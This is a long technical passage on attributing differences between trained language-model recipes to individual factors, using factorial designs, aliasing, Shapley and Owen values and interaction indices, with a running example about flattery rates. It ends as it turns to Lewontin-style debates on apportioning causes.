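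The gain in precision applies only to averages. With one run per cell, a team can detect main effects of about 4 points, which is enough for D and R but not for L. Detecting L's main effect of 1.5 points would take seven runs per cell. The effect of reverting D in recipe B is still estimated from just two cells, unless the team assumes that higher-order interactions are small and uses the other cells to predict those two.

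### Half the cells, and what they mix together

A fractional factorial design trains only a balanced selection of the combinations. For three factors, a common choice is half of the cells: D alone, R alone, L alone, and all three together. Each factor is new in two of these cells and old in two. The effect of L then appears to be

(10 + 34)/2 − (12 + 16)/2 = 8 points,

more than five times its actual main effect of 1.5.

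The reason is aliasing, which means that the chosen runs cannot separate two effects. Among these four cells, L is new exactly when D and R match, so the comparison that measures L also measures the D–R interaction. The result is the sum of the two, 1.5 + 6.5 = 8. In the other half of the cells (recipe A and the three pairs), the same comparison gives the effect of L minus the interaction.

| Factor | All eight cells | D, R, L, DRL | A, DR, DL, RL |
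|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9.0 | 10 | 8 |
| R | 13.0 | 14 | 12 |
| L | 1.5 | 8 | −5 |

A team that trained the first half would conclude that longer reinforcement learning makes the model much more flattering, and a team that trained the second half would conclude the opposite. More seeds would not help either team, because they only reduce noise, and the aliasing comes from the choice of combinations.

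Multiplication gives the full list of aliases. If +1 stands for a new setting and −1 for an old one, then D × R × L = +1 in all four cells of the first half. Multiplying both sides by L gives D × R = L, so L is aliased with the D–R interaction. In the same way, D is aliased with R–L and R with D–L. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the engineering statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, uses the same three-factor design as its example. The usual justification for accepting these aliases is the assumption that interactions are small compared with main effects, which NIST calls "sparsity of effects". In the running example, that assumption is wrong for the most important interaction.

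A team explaining a gap has a safeguard that takes little extra work. It already has both finished models, and the first half contains only recipe B. Comparing L alone with recipe A shows no change, which is hard to reconcile with an 8-point effect and suggests an interaction.

### Resolution and cost

Statisticians grade fractional designs by resolution, written as a Roman numeral. In a resolution III design, such as the one above, main effects are aliased with pairwise interactions. Resolution IV separates main effects from pairwise interactions but leaves some pairwise interactions aliased with each other. Resolution V also separates pairwise interactions from each other, leaving main effects and pairwise interactions aliased only with interactions of three or more factors. As *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) points out, a fractional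 design always has some aliasing if interactions of every order are possible.

The table gives the number of models in the smallest standard designs, with one run each.

| Factors | All combinations | Resolution IV or better | Resolution V or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 128 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 128 |

Full designs become wasteful as the number of factors grows. With five factors, half of the information in the 32 cells is about interactions of three or more factors, according to the lecture notes *Fractional factorial designs*. If those interactions are negligible, 16 cells are enough.

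A design that tests four factors in eight runs is useful for explaining a gap because the runs can include both finished models. According to Rocke (2025), *Fractional Factorial Designs*, such a design can estimate an overall average, four main effects, and three sums of two pairwise interactions each. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used one to test four additions to a coding agent. They added tools and instructions and did not retrain the model, but the arithmetic is the same. On their validation tasks, the main effects on a quality score from 0 to 1 were −0.037 for a document search tool, −0.008 for an automatic check before finishing, +0.011 for an optional validator and +0.008 for a memory aid. Before rounding, these effects add up exactly to the −0.025 difference between the agent with all four additions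 and the agent with none.

That agreement is automatic in this design, as it is in sequential decompositions, so it doesn't confirm the split. The eight cells may also leave out the combination a team most wants to know about. Ho and colleagues had to test the combination they predicted would be best separately, and it scored 0.911, slightly below the 0.921 of one they had already tried.

### Five changes to a small language model

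Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied a resolution V design to the training of small language models. The study covers five published improvements:

- E replaces most feed-forward layers with a mixture of experts.
- M trains the main weight matrices with the optimizer Muon instead of AdamW.
- H replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of recurrent memory.
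- S adds extra normalization.
- G adds a gate to the output of each attention layer.

Sengupta trained the 16 of the 32 combinations in which an odd number of changes is switched on, each with two seeds, for a total of 32 runs. Each model used about 51 million parameters per token and trained on 300 million tokens. Together, the runs processed 9.6 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3.

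The table shows the five main effects and the six largest interactions, averaged over the two seeds. Each is a difference in loss, in nats (natural-logarithm units), so negative numbers are improvements. A drop of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average.

| Contrast | Aliased with | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| E | G–M–S–H | −0.0983 |
| M | G–S–E–H | −0.0506 |
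| H | G–M–S–E | −0.0365 |
| S | G–M–E–H | −0.0194 |
| G | M–S–E–H | +0.0018 |
| M–H | G–S–E | +0.0122 |
| G–M | S–E–H | +0.0116 |
| S–E | G–M–H | −0.0111 |
| M–E | G–S–H | −0.0092 |
| G–E | M–S–H | −0.0068 |
| G–S | M–E–H | −0.0052 |

Four of the five changes clearly help, and their gains mostly add up. The interactions are smaller but repeatable, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two seeds across the ten pairwise contrasts. They are also large enough to matter when improvements are modest. If the M–H contrast comes from the interaction between Muon and the hybrid layers, Muon lowers the loss by 0.063 without those layers and by 0.038 with them.

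Repeating the runs changed which effects Sengupta could distinguish from noise. With one run per combination, the design has 16 measurements and 16 quantities to estimate, which leaves no data for estimating σ. He first used a method that assumes most effects are near zero and treats their spread as noise, and got a σ of about 0.020 nats. The repeated runs gave 0.0036 nats. The first estimate was too high because many of the effects were real. Only E, M and H stood out from the noise under that estimate, but S and all six interactions in the table also did under the second.

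The attention gate is the clearest example of how testing one factor at a time can mislead. Adding it alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, about as much as extra normalization does on average. Averaged across the 16 combinations, however, the gate raised the loss by 0.0018 nats, which is within the margin of error.

Pairwise interactions don't seem to explain why the gate lowers the loss by 0.019 nats when it is added alone to the baseline. The G–M contrast implies that the gate lowers the loss by about 0.010 with AdamW, which the baseline uses, and raises it by 0.013 with Muon. But the gate also seems to work better with experts and extra normalization, which the baseline lacks. Together, the gate's main effect and its four pairwise contrasts predict a change of about +0.001 when the gate is added alone. The discrepancy of 0.020 nats is about four times its standard error,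 so it is unlikely to be noise.

Interactions of three or more factors must therefore make up most of the difference, which is the combined total of 16 such interactions. They could all be tiny, in which case the table is nearly right. But a single interaction of 0.02 would be larger than any pairwise contrast in the table and would make the contrast it is aliased with seriously wrong. Repeating the same 16 combinations cannot show which is the case, as Sengupta notes, but training some of the other 16 combinations could.

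The model with all five changes had the lowest loss at both seeds, but Sengupta did not train a version with only the gate removed. That missing model would be especially useful to a developer deciding whether to keep the gate, because comparing the two would show whether the gate helps or hurts in the best recipe.

Each of the five changes also has more than one part, and a factorial design separates the changes from one another but not the parts within a change. The mixture of experts roughly triples the model's total parameters, from 51 to 161 million, so its gain may come partly from extra capacity. The gate comes with narrower feed-forward layers, which keep the number of active parameters about the same. Muon has its own learning rate, and the hybrid also removes the position encoding from the two remaining attention layers.

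### Seven model recipes and seven data corpora

Factors can have more than two settings. An experiment from September 2026 crossed seven model recipes with seven data corpora, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, covered architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained each of the 49 combinations once with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They also trained models with up to 10^19 FLOPs to measure compute-equivalent gains.

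At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of improvements in model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. An additive formula with one term for the model recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in the 49 scores. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent.

If the gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44 times over six years. The measured joint gain, from the 2019 model recipe and data to those of 2025, was 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times. Compounding does not explain the mismatch, because the separate yearly gains of 1.24 and 1.51 do compound to roughly 3.7 and 12.0. Random error does not easily explain it either; the product of the yearly gains, 1.87, exceeds 1.57 by a little over two standard errors, assuming the errors are independent.

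Because of the mismatch, the gain attributed to each factor depends heavily on which one is improved first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, improving the data first gives a factor of 12 for the data and only about 1.25 for the model recipe. Improving the model recipe first gives a factor of 3.7 for the model recipe and about 4 for the data. On a logarithmic scale, the data accounts for 92% of the joint gain when it is improved first and 52% when it is improved second.

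The 88% figure is much weaker evidence of independence than it appears. In a balanced two-level design, the variance splits in proportion to the squares of the contrasts. In the running example, the squared main effects sum to 252.25, out of 296.75 for all seven contrasts, so main effects explain 85% of the variance. Yet D's credit in a sequential decomposition still ranges from 2 to 17 points. A strong interaction can therefore account for only 12 or 15% of the variance. With one run per cell, the grid's remaining 12% also includes seed noise.

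Several explanations could account for the missing factor of three:

- The improvements may partly replace each other, with better data giving a small model some of what a better recipe would have given it.
- Benchmark scores and compute are different scales, so gains that add up in points need not multiply in compute. If scores rise more steeply at low compute, each point is worth a smaller multiple of compute there, and the best recipe needs so little compute that its gain depends on that steep part of the curve.
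- Tuning may have been uneven. The researchers considered the learning rate the most important hyperparameter and tuned little else, and they expect the true uncertainty about the model recipes to be larger than their error bars.

Training the four corner combinations with several seeds at every compute budget would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, the result may not carry over to large models. The largest budget was less than a thousandth of a typical large training run of 2023, and the researchers suspect that many model improvements are valuable mainly because they make much larger runs possible.

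### Why variance shares depend on the settings tested

Splitting variance among factors, as in the 88% figure, is called analysis of variance. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) used it to compare the effects of data and hyperparameters in models that learn from a small amount of Arabic text. They trained 175 models of 150 million parameters each, one for each combination of seven corpus sizes (25 million to 2 billion tokens), five learning rates and five values of weight decay.

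Corpus size explained 58.1% of the variance in loss, its interaction with the learning rate 37.5%, and the learning rate alone 4.4%. Weight decay explained almost nothing. The interaction arose because models trained on large corpora learned far too little at the lowest learning rate, while those trained on small corpora were less affected.

Jeha and colleagues add the first two figures and say that corpus size accounts for 96% of the variance. But the interaction depends just as much on the learning rate, which by the same reasoning accounts for 42%. The two shares add up to 138% because both include the interaction. The same double counting makes the effects of the single removals in the running example add up to more than the gap.

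The shares also depend on which settings the grid includes. When Jeha and colleagues kept only the best 8 to 10 of the 25 hyperparameter combinations, the share of corpus size alone rose to 94–96%. With 15 combinations, it was about 80%. The trained models were the same, but dropping the poor learning rates removed most of the interaction.

A factor's apparent importance depends on the range over which it is tested. If the behavior changes linearly with the factor, doubling that range doubles the difference in behavior between the factor's extreme settings and quadruples its contribution to the variance. A researcher can therefore make almost any factor look dominant by varying it widely and the others little.

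A few failed runs can have a similar effect. In a second grid, which mixed Arabic with English, main effects explained 84% of the variance for models with 380 million parameters but only 12% for models with 1.43 billion. For the larger models, main effects and pairwise interactions together left 39% of the variance unexplained. Excluding the five worst hyperparameter combinations reduced the unexplained share to about 4%.

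These percentages help a developer who wants to know which setting matters most to get right within a given range, and Jeha and colleagues used them mainly for that purpose. They are less useful for explaining the gap between two finished models, where the two recipes already fix the settings to compare. Squaring also removes the direction of each effect and exaggerates the large ones. In the running example, L accounts for less than 1% of the variance, although its main effect is about 6% of the gap.

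### When one factor cannot change alone

A factorial design assumes that a developer can set each factor independently. The proportions of a data mixture cannot be set this way, because with a fixed number of training tokens, more code means less of something else. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) treats this as a problem that statisticians have long studied in literal recipes, such as those for food products.

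One reanalysis covered 512 tiny language models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 kinds of text. A formula with a term for each kind of text and each pair has 153 terms, so the reanalysis used a method that sets weak terms to zero. Several kinds of text that looked weak on their own were useful when combined with others, especially ordinary web text. Assigning each kind of text a fixed value per token would therefore misstate their value.

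In simulations based on the same models, Mao and Du needed about 25% fewer training runs to recover the relevant ranking of mixtures when they selected the most informative mixtures instead of drawing them at random.

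## Shapley values: averaging over every order

A sequential decomposition divides the whole gap, but its credits depend on the switching order. Main effects don't depend on any order, but in the running example they add up to 23.5 points instead of 24. The Shapley value avoids both problems by averaging a factor's credit over every order in which a team could switch the factors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s for dividing the earnings of players who cooperate. Here the factors are the players and the gap is the earnings.

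In the six orders of the running example, the new data (D) get credits of 2, 2, 14, 17, 3 and 17 points, an average of 9.17. The new reward (R) averages 13.17 and the longer reinforcement learning (L) 1.67. These averages add up to 24 because the credits in each order add up to 24. They are 38%, 55% and 7% of the 24-point gap.

### From orders to cells

D's credit in an order depends only on which factors come before it, not on how those factors are arranged. The Shapley value can therefore use the cells directly, without a list of orders. For factor i out of k factors, it is

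φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The second bracket is the effect of switching i when the factors in S are already new. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those factors come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the earlier factors and (k − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the later ones, out of k! orders in total.

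With three factors, the weights are 1/3 when no other factor is new, 1/6 for each case with one, and 1/3 when both are. For the new data this gives

2/3 + 14/6 + 3/6 + 17/3 = 9.17.

A main effect weights the four effects equally, at 1/4 each. The Shapley value puts more weight on the effects measured next to recipe A and next to recipe B.

The average is also the same whichever recipe the team starts from, because reverting factors from B to A follows the same paths backwards. Single additions and single removals, by contrast, gave different totals, 8 and 42 points.

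### Four conditions and the only rule that meets them

Averaging over orders may look like an arbitrary compromise. But it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, set out for economists:

- The credits add up to the gap.
- Two factors that have the same effect in every situation get the same credit.
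- A factor that never changes the behavior gets no credit.
- If the behavior is the sum of two measurements, each factor's credit is the sum of its credits for the two. The same goes for averages. If half of the test prompts are about essays and half about business plans, a factor's credit for overall flattery is the average of its credits for the two halves.

Main effects fail the first condition, and a sequential decomposition in one fixed order fails the second.

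To see why only one rule is left, break the table of cells into dividends. A combination's dividend is the part of its effect that no smaller combination already produces. The dividends of D and R are their single additions to recipe A, 2 and 6 points, and the dividend of the pair is their 12-point interaction. In general, the dividend of a set S is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty set.

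| Combination | Dividend | Credit to D | Credit to R | Credit to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, R | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D, L | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R, L | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D, R, L | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total | 24 | 9.17 | 13.17 | 1.67 |

If a behavior has only one dividend, the 12 points for D and R, its rate rises by 12 when both are new and otherwise stays the same. L never changes the rate, so it gets no credit. D and R are interchangeable, so they get equal credit, and because the credits must add up to 12, each gets 6. The same argument determines the credits for every other row, and the fourth condition lets us add the rows together.

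The Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the factors involved. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) writes a factor's credit as the sum of m(S)/|S| over all combinations S that contain it.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth condition, and someone explaining flattery may not care how credits behave when measurements are added together. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) relies on a 1985 theorem by H. P. Young that uses monotonicity instead. Monotonicity means that if the table changes and a factor's effect doesn't fall in any situation, its credit doesn't fall either. Combined with equal treatment and credits that add up to the total, this condition again leaves only the Shapley value.

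### Why main effects come so close

Game theorists call a main effect the Banzhaf value. It differs from the Shapley value only in how it treats interactions of three or more factors.

The 12-point dividend of D and R counts toward D's effect whenever R is already new. This happens in half of the orders and half of the settings of the other factors, so D gets 6 points under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. The 2-point three-way dividend counts toward D's effect only when R and L are both already new, which happens in a third of the orders but only a quarter of the settings. The Shapley value therefore gives D a third of those 2 points, and the Banzhaf value gives it a quarter. With a quarter each, D, R and L get 1.5 points in total, and the remaining 0.5 is exactly what the main effects fail to account for.

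When all interactions are pairwise, main effects are Shapley values, so a factorial experiment that estimates the main effects well also gives the Shapley values. Research on hyperparameters gives some idea of how accurate it is to assume that all interactions are pairwise. Wever and colleagues extended the ablation paths of Fawcett and Hoos, which follow one order from a default configuration to a tuned one, by considering every subset of the changed settings. They found many interactions among larger groups of settings, but interactions of up to three settings, one more than the pairwise assumption allows, captured most of the explanatory power. Language models call for caution too, because pairwise interactions could not explain the effect of Sengupta's attention gate on the baseline model.

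HyperSHAP also shows that a Shapley value applies only to the comparison it was computed from. For a Transformer language model, the initial learning rate received most of the credit for the improvement from the default configuration to the tuned one. Wever and colleagues then redefined the cells so that the settings in S took the best values available with the others at their defaults, rather than their values in the tuned configuration. Under this definition, the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum were equally important, with a negative interaction, because tuning either one could have brought a similar gain. The tuning program had used the learning rate. Even when a factor has a high Shapley value, changing something else might have produced the same gap.

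### From payoffs to statistics

Using Shapley's rule to explain a statistic rather than to divide money owes much to research on inequality. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013; circulated since 1999) developed a general method that treats each input to a calculation as a player and the result as what the players produce together. *Inequality decomposition values* similarly applies the Shapley value to divide a measure of income inequality among sources of income. According to Audoly and colleagues, economists have since used the method to explain differences in wealth by race and the gap in post-secondary education between people with and without an early disability.

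Moehle and colleagues applied the Shapley value to investment strategies, where a cell is a simulation of past trading with some features of the strategy switched on. Their main example has seven features: five forecasts of returns, a term for taxes and a limit on risk. Adding only the risk limit to a portfolio that tracks the market does nothing, because that portfolio already has low risk, so one-at-a-time attribution gives the limit no credit for reducing risk. The limit does reduce risk once the forecasts push the portfolio toward riskier positions, and the Shapley value includes those cases. Seven features need at most 128 simulations, which takes far less compute than training 128 language models.

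### Is an equal split fair?

A common and accurate criticism of Shapley values is that they split joint effects equally by convention. The D–R interaction appears only when both factors are present, and the cells give no reason to favor one over the other. Each factor gets 6 points because the method treats them alike, so the 6 points don't measure how much flattery each one produced.

Sometimes information outside the table favors one order. Moehle and colleagues discuss a fund that returned 8.3% when its benchmark returned 6.4%. Using only the fund's choice of countries would have returned 5.2%, and using only its choice of stocks 9.4%. A standard method in finance credits countries first because managers often make that decision first. It gives −1.2 points to countries and 3.1 to stocks, while the Shapley value gives −1.15 and 3.05. The choice of method hardly matters here, but it matters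 a lot in the running example, where a developer who had settled on the new data before considering a new reward could reasonably credit the reward with all 12 points of their interaction.

A partial remedy is to report the range along with the average, as in "9.17 points, and between 2 and 17 depending on the order", so that readers can see how much of D's credit comes from the convention. Audoly and colleagues praise two economists who published their results for several orders. The range shows how much depends on whether a joint effect can be divided into shares, but it doesn't settle that question.

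Percentage shares need care because they can be negative or exceed 100% when factors have opposite effects. The fund's return exceeded the benchmark by 1.9 points, and stock selection's share of that difference is 161% while country selection's is −61%. Shares also depend on the scale used. Taking logarithms of the flattery rates, which compares them as ratios, changes the shares in the running example to 36% for D, 59% for R and 5% for L.

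### How the list of factors affects the credits

The Shapley value treats all factors on the list alike, so the credits depend on how the team drew up the list. Suppose the team counts the reward and the length of reinforcement learning as one factor. Four cells remain, with rates of 10, 12, 17 and 34. D now adds 2 points in one order and 17 in the other, so its credit rises from 9.17 to 9.5, even though the models are the same. The credit rises because D now shares the 2 points from the three-way interaction with one other factor instead of two, and so gets half of them instead of a third.

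Splitting a factor can distort credit more. The new reward might consist of a scoring model and its instructions, neither of which has any effect without the other. If the team lists them separately, the 12-point interaction between D and R becomes an interaction among three factors. D's share of it drops from 6 points to 4, and D's total credit drops from 9.17 to 7. A team could therefore play down the role of its data just by describing the reward in more detail.

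The Owen value, introduced by Guillermo Owen in 1977, addresses this by letting the team put related factors into groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group come one right after another. With R and L in one group and D on its own, four orders qualify:

| Order | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, R, L | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| D, L, R | 2 | 21 | 1 |
| R, L, D | 17 | 6 | 1 |
| L, R, D | 17 | 7 | 0 |
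| Average | 9.5 | 13 | 1.5 |

D still gets 9.5 points, as it did when R and L were a single factor, and R and L now split their group's 14.5 points. Likewise, if the scoring model and its instructions form a group, D's credit stays at 9.17 when they are listed separately.

The Owen value still requires the team to choose the groups, but that choice is easier to defend. Data, reward and training length are natural groups for most developers, and the team can choose them before seeing any results. Grouping also saves training runs, as Audoly and colleagues point out. Ten factors in three groups need only eight cells if group-level credits are enough.

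### When some cells cannot exist

The formula uses all 2^k cells, but some of them may be impossible. Suppose the longer reinforcement learning works only with the new reward. Then the cells with L but not R don't exist, and only three of the six orders remain: D, R, L; R, D, L; and R, L, D. Averaging over these three is a natural fix, but it changes the credits considerably. D rises to 11 points and L to 3, while R falls to 10.

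As before, the prerequisite R loses credit. Because R has to come before L, it also comes before D in two of the three allowed orders, and in those two D gets all the credit for the joint effect of R and D.

Another repair is to fill in the missing cells by assuming that L does nothing until R is new. The rate with L alone is then 10, as in recipe A, and the rate with D and L is 12, as with D alone. The ordinary formula now gives quite different results:

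| Method | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cells exist | 9.17 | 13.17 | 1.67 |
| Average over the three allowed orders | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Missing cells filled in | 9 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

Both repairs use the same six real cells and divide up all 24 points, but they rank the data and the reward differently. Filling in the missing cells seems better when "L without R" has an obvious meaning, such as a longer schedule for a training stage that has no effect. If it has no meaning, treating R and L as one factor avoids inventing cells, but L then gets no separate credit.

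### Sampling orders

For ten factors, the full calculation needs 1,024 models. A team can instead draw orders at random, train the models along each one, and average each factor's credit across the orders. These averages still add up to the gap.

If a factor's credit has a standard deviation of s across orders, averaging over n random orders gives a standard error of s/√n. For D in the running example, s is 6.9 points, so 12 orders would give a standard error of 2 points and 48 orders would give 1. Sampling is unnecessary in that example because it has only eight cells. But if a factor's credit varied as much in a ten-factor recipe, 48 orders would give the same 1-point standard error and require at most 434 models, less than half of the full set.

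Pairing each order with its reverse can help a lot. In any one order, the later of two interacting factors receives their whole interaction, and in the reverse order the other factor does, so the average splits it equally. If all interactions are pairwise, averaging one order with its reverse gives exact Shapley values, which takes only 20 cells for ten factors. In the running example, the order D, R, L and its reverse give 9.5, 12.5 and 2 points, close to the true values despite the three-way interaction.

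Duersch and colleagues in effect used this design when they switched the five components of their crystal model on and then off in the same sequence. Averaging the two measurements for each component gives a credit in loss of +0.0065 for rms-bias and −0.017 for mlp-bias, both much smaller than the changes in either direction.

Pairing reduces the number of different recipes needed, but it doesn't improve precision. With one run in each of the 20 cells, every credit has a standard error of σ, the seed noise. A balanced factorial design with 20 runs would give main effects a standard error of about 0.45σ. Pairing is most useful when setting up another recipe takes a lot of work and repeating one is easy, or when seed noise is low.

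Moehle and colleagues suggest sampling single effects instead of whole orders. For each factor, they randomly pick how many other factors are active, then which ones, and measure what the factor adds. In a test with ten factors, this was more accurate than sampling orders for any given number of configurations. The resulting credits do not quite add up to the total, and rescaling them to fix this made them only slightly less accurate. However, the test function was noiseless and quadratic, so all its interactions were pairwise, and averaging over one order and its reverse would have given the exact Shapley values.

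In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on different combinations of groups of news articles and estimated each group's Shapley value from 128 of the combinations. KernelSHAP, an estimator designed for Shapley values, had a median error of 12% relative to the size of the true values. Methods that first used a model to predict the outcomes of the missing combinations had errors of 33% to 37%.

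As Heidari and colleagues point out, training every cell at one seed gives Shapley values that are exact for that seed but are not averages over training randomness. A developer usually wants those averages. Shapley values are also more sensitive to seed noise than main effects are. With one run per cell, the standard error of a Shapley value is 0.75σ for three factors and 0.22σ for ten, compared with 0.71σ and 0.06σ for a main effect. Shapley values are noisier because they put extra weight on the few cells near recipes A and B, so a team with runs to spare should repeat those cells first.

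### Reporting joint effects without dividing them

Very different tables can have the same Shapley values. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds if its training data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, the same as if each group independently added a quarter of the performance. The model succeeds when trained on groups 1 and 3 but fails when trained on groups 1 and 2, even though the Shapley values add up to 1/2 for both pairs.

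The loss of information also shows up in real training runs. In one experiment with eight groups of training data, a fitted model's direct predictions for unseen combinations of groups had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured outcomes. The correlation fell to 0.39 when Heidari and colleagues reduced the same model to one Shapley value per group and predicted by adding those values.

Interaction indices keep joint effects separate by averaging the interaction between two factors over the settings of the others. The interaction between D and R is 12 points with the short reinforcement learning run and 14 with the longer one. The Banzhaf interaction index weights all settings equally, which gives 13, twice the D–R contrast in the factorial design. The older Shapley interaction index uses weights based on orders, and with three factors it also gives 13.

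*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) introduced an index that, unlike the previous two, is designed to divide up the gap. The user chooses the largest size of combination to report. Smaller combinations keep their own dividends, and the index splits the dividend of any larger combination equally among the combinations of the chosen size within it. If the largest size is pairs, the 2-point three-way dividend in the running example adds two thirds of a point to each pair.

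| Effect | Dividends | Shapley–Taylor index | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 2 | 9.17 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 13.17 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| D–R | 12 | 12.67 | 13 |
| D–L | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| R–L | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| D–R–L | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 41 |

The middle column is probably the most informative summary of this gap, because it separates the 8 points from single additions from the 16 from combinations. But unlike the Shapley value, this index depends on which recipe the team starts from. If the team starts from recipe B and reverts factors, it gives 42 points to the single reversions and −18 to the pairs. Both versions add up to 24, so a team has to say which recipe it started from.

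### An interaction that changed sign during training

Heidari and colleagues also tracked Shapley values and interactions during training. Their models learned to solve arithmetic problems step by step. The training problems contained two, three, four or five operators, and the researchers randomly split each of these four sets in half to make eight groups. They trained models on all 256 combinations of these groups, using three seeds for each combination, and tested every model after every second pass through its data.

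For problems with five operators, the data with three and four operators received much of the credit early on. Their contribution then leveled off or declined, and the five-operator data became the most important. The two halves of the five-operator data complemented each other around the time the models were learning to solve these problems. By the end they were redundant, with a Banzhaf interaction of about −0.20 (−0.22 to −0.17 across seeds), meaning that having both raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points less than the sum of their separate effects. A plausible explanation is that the models at first needed the examples from both halves to learn, but after longer training one half was nearly enough.

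At one stage, interactions also accounted for up to about 66% of the variation in accuracy between combinations, which is the share that no formula giving each group a fixed contribution could explain. By the end of training, they accounted for about 22%. Training length is part of the recipe, so an interaction between two groups of data that changes with it is a three-way interaction. A developer who calculated Shapley values for the data at an early checkpoint would get a different ranking from one who waited for the finished model, even if both had measured every combination.

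## Whether interacting causes have shares

Shapley values split joint effects equally by convention, and there may be no fact on which a better method could base the split. Since the 1970s, biologists and philosophers of science have argued about whether interacting causes have shares of their joint effect. If they don't, neither a different method nor more training runs would solve the problem of dividing the 24-point gap in the running example.

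The best-known statement of the argument is Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. Lewontin thought it would be absurd to compare their contributions by volume if one man mixed the mortar and the other laid the bricks. He thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

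### Growth curves that cross

Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by asking instead how much of the variation in height across a population comes from genetic differences. Analysis of variance gives an answer, but Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which environments the population lives in. The invented heights below, in centimeters, follow one of his graphs.

| | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C |
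|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety 1 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Variety 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 |

Over all four temperatures, both varieties average 13 cm. Analysis of variance therefore attributes none of the variation to genes, 80% to temperature and 20% to their interaction. If the plants grow only at 15 and 20 degrees, genes account for 44% of the variation. They also account for 44% at 25 and 30 degrees, but the other variety is taller there.

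The genetic share also doesn't measure how much variation would remain if all the plants had the same environment. When the plants grow at 20 and 25 degrees, the genetic share is zero and the variance in height is 5. Moving them all to 15 degrees removes all the variation in temperature but raises the variance in height to 9.

Lewontin was responding in part to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued in 1969 that IQ was about 80% heritable and that the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans was therefore too large to have environmental causes. Lewontin replied that even a trait with a heritability of 100% can change completely when the environment does, since otherwise inherited metabolic diseases would be untreatable. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) places his paper in his wider campaign against biological determinism.

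Crossing curves occur in real data. Lewontin plotted older measurements of how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. A few lines survived poorly at all three, but most differed in how they responded to temperature, and many of the curves crossed.

He allowed one exception, for parallel curves. The difference between two varieties is then the same at every temperature, so it doesn't matter which temperatures a researcher samples. That is right about the difference, but the genetic share of the variance would still shrink if the researcher sampled a wider range of temperatures.

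Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects instead that Lewontin's examples blur the line between effects and measurable factors. Plotting temperature on the horizontal axis requires already knowing what differs between environments, but in a field trial the researcher may know only that the plants grew in different places.

### Forces that add

Some causes do have shares. Elliott Sober's 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* opens with the question of whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two add up to the total force.

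This works because a physicist can calculate each force from facts about this particle and its surroundings, without looking at other particles. Each force is also the same whether or not the other is present, so gravity contributes exactly as much alongside electricity as it does alone.

A plant's height fails the second test, because neither genes nor environment produces any height without the other. Analysis of variance doesn't solve this problem, and it also fails the first test. Northcott (2006) points out in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that the method uses the heights of all the plants in the table, although the other plants don't affect how tall this plant grows. Sober concluded that different sciences understand the question of causal responsibility differently.

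In the running example, a team can calculate every effect from the eight cells alone. But the effect of the new data depends on the reward, so the data, unlike a force, have no fixed contribution.

### Lung cancer among insulation workers

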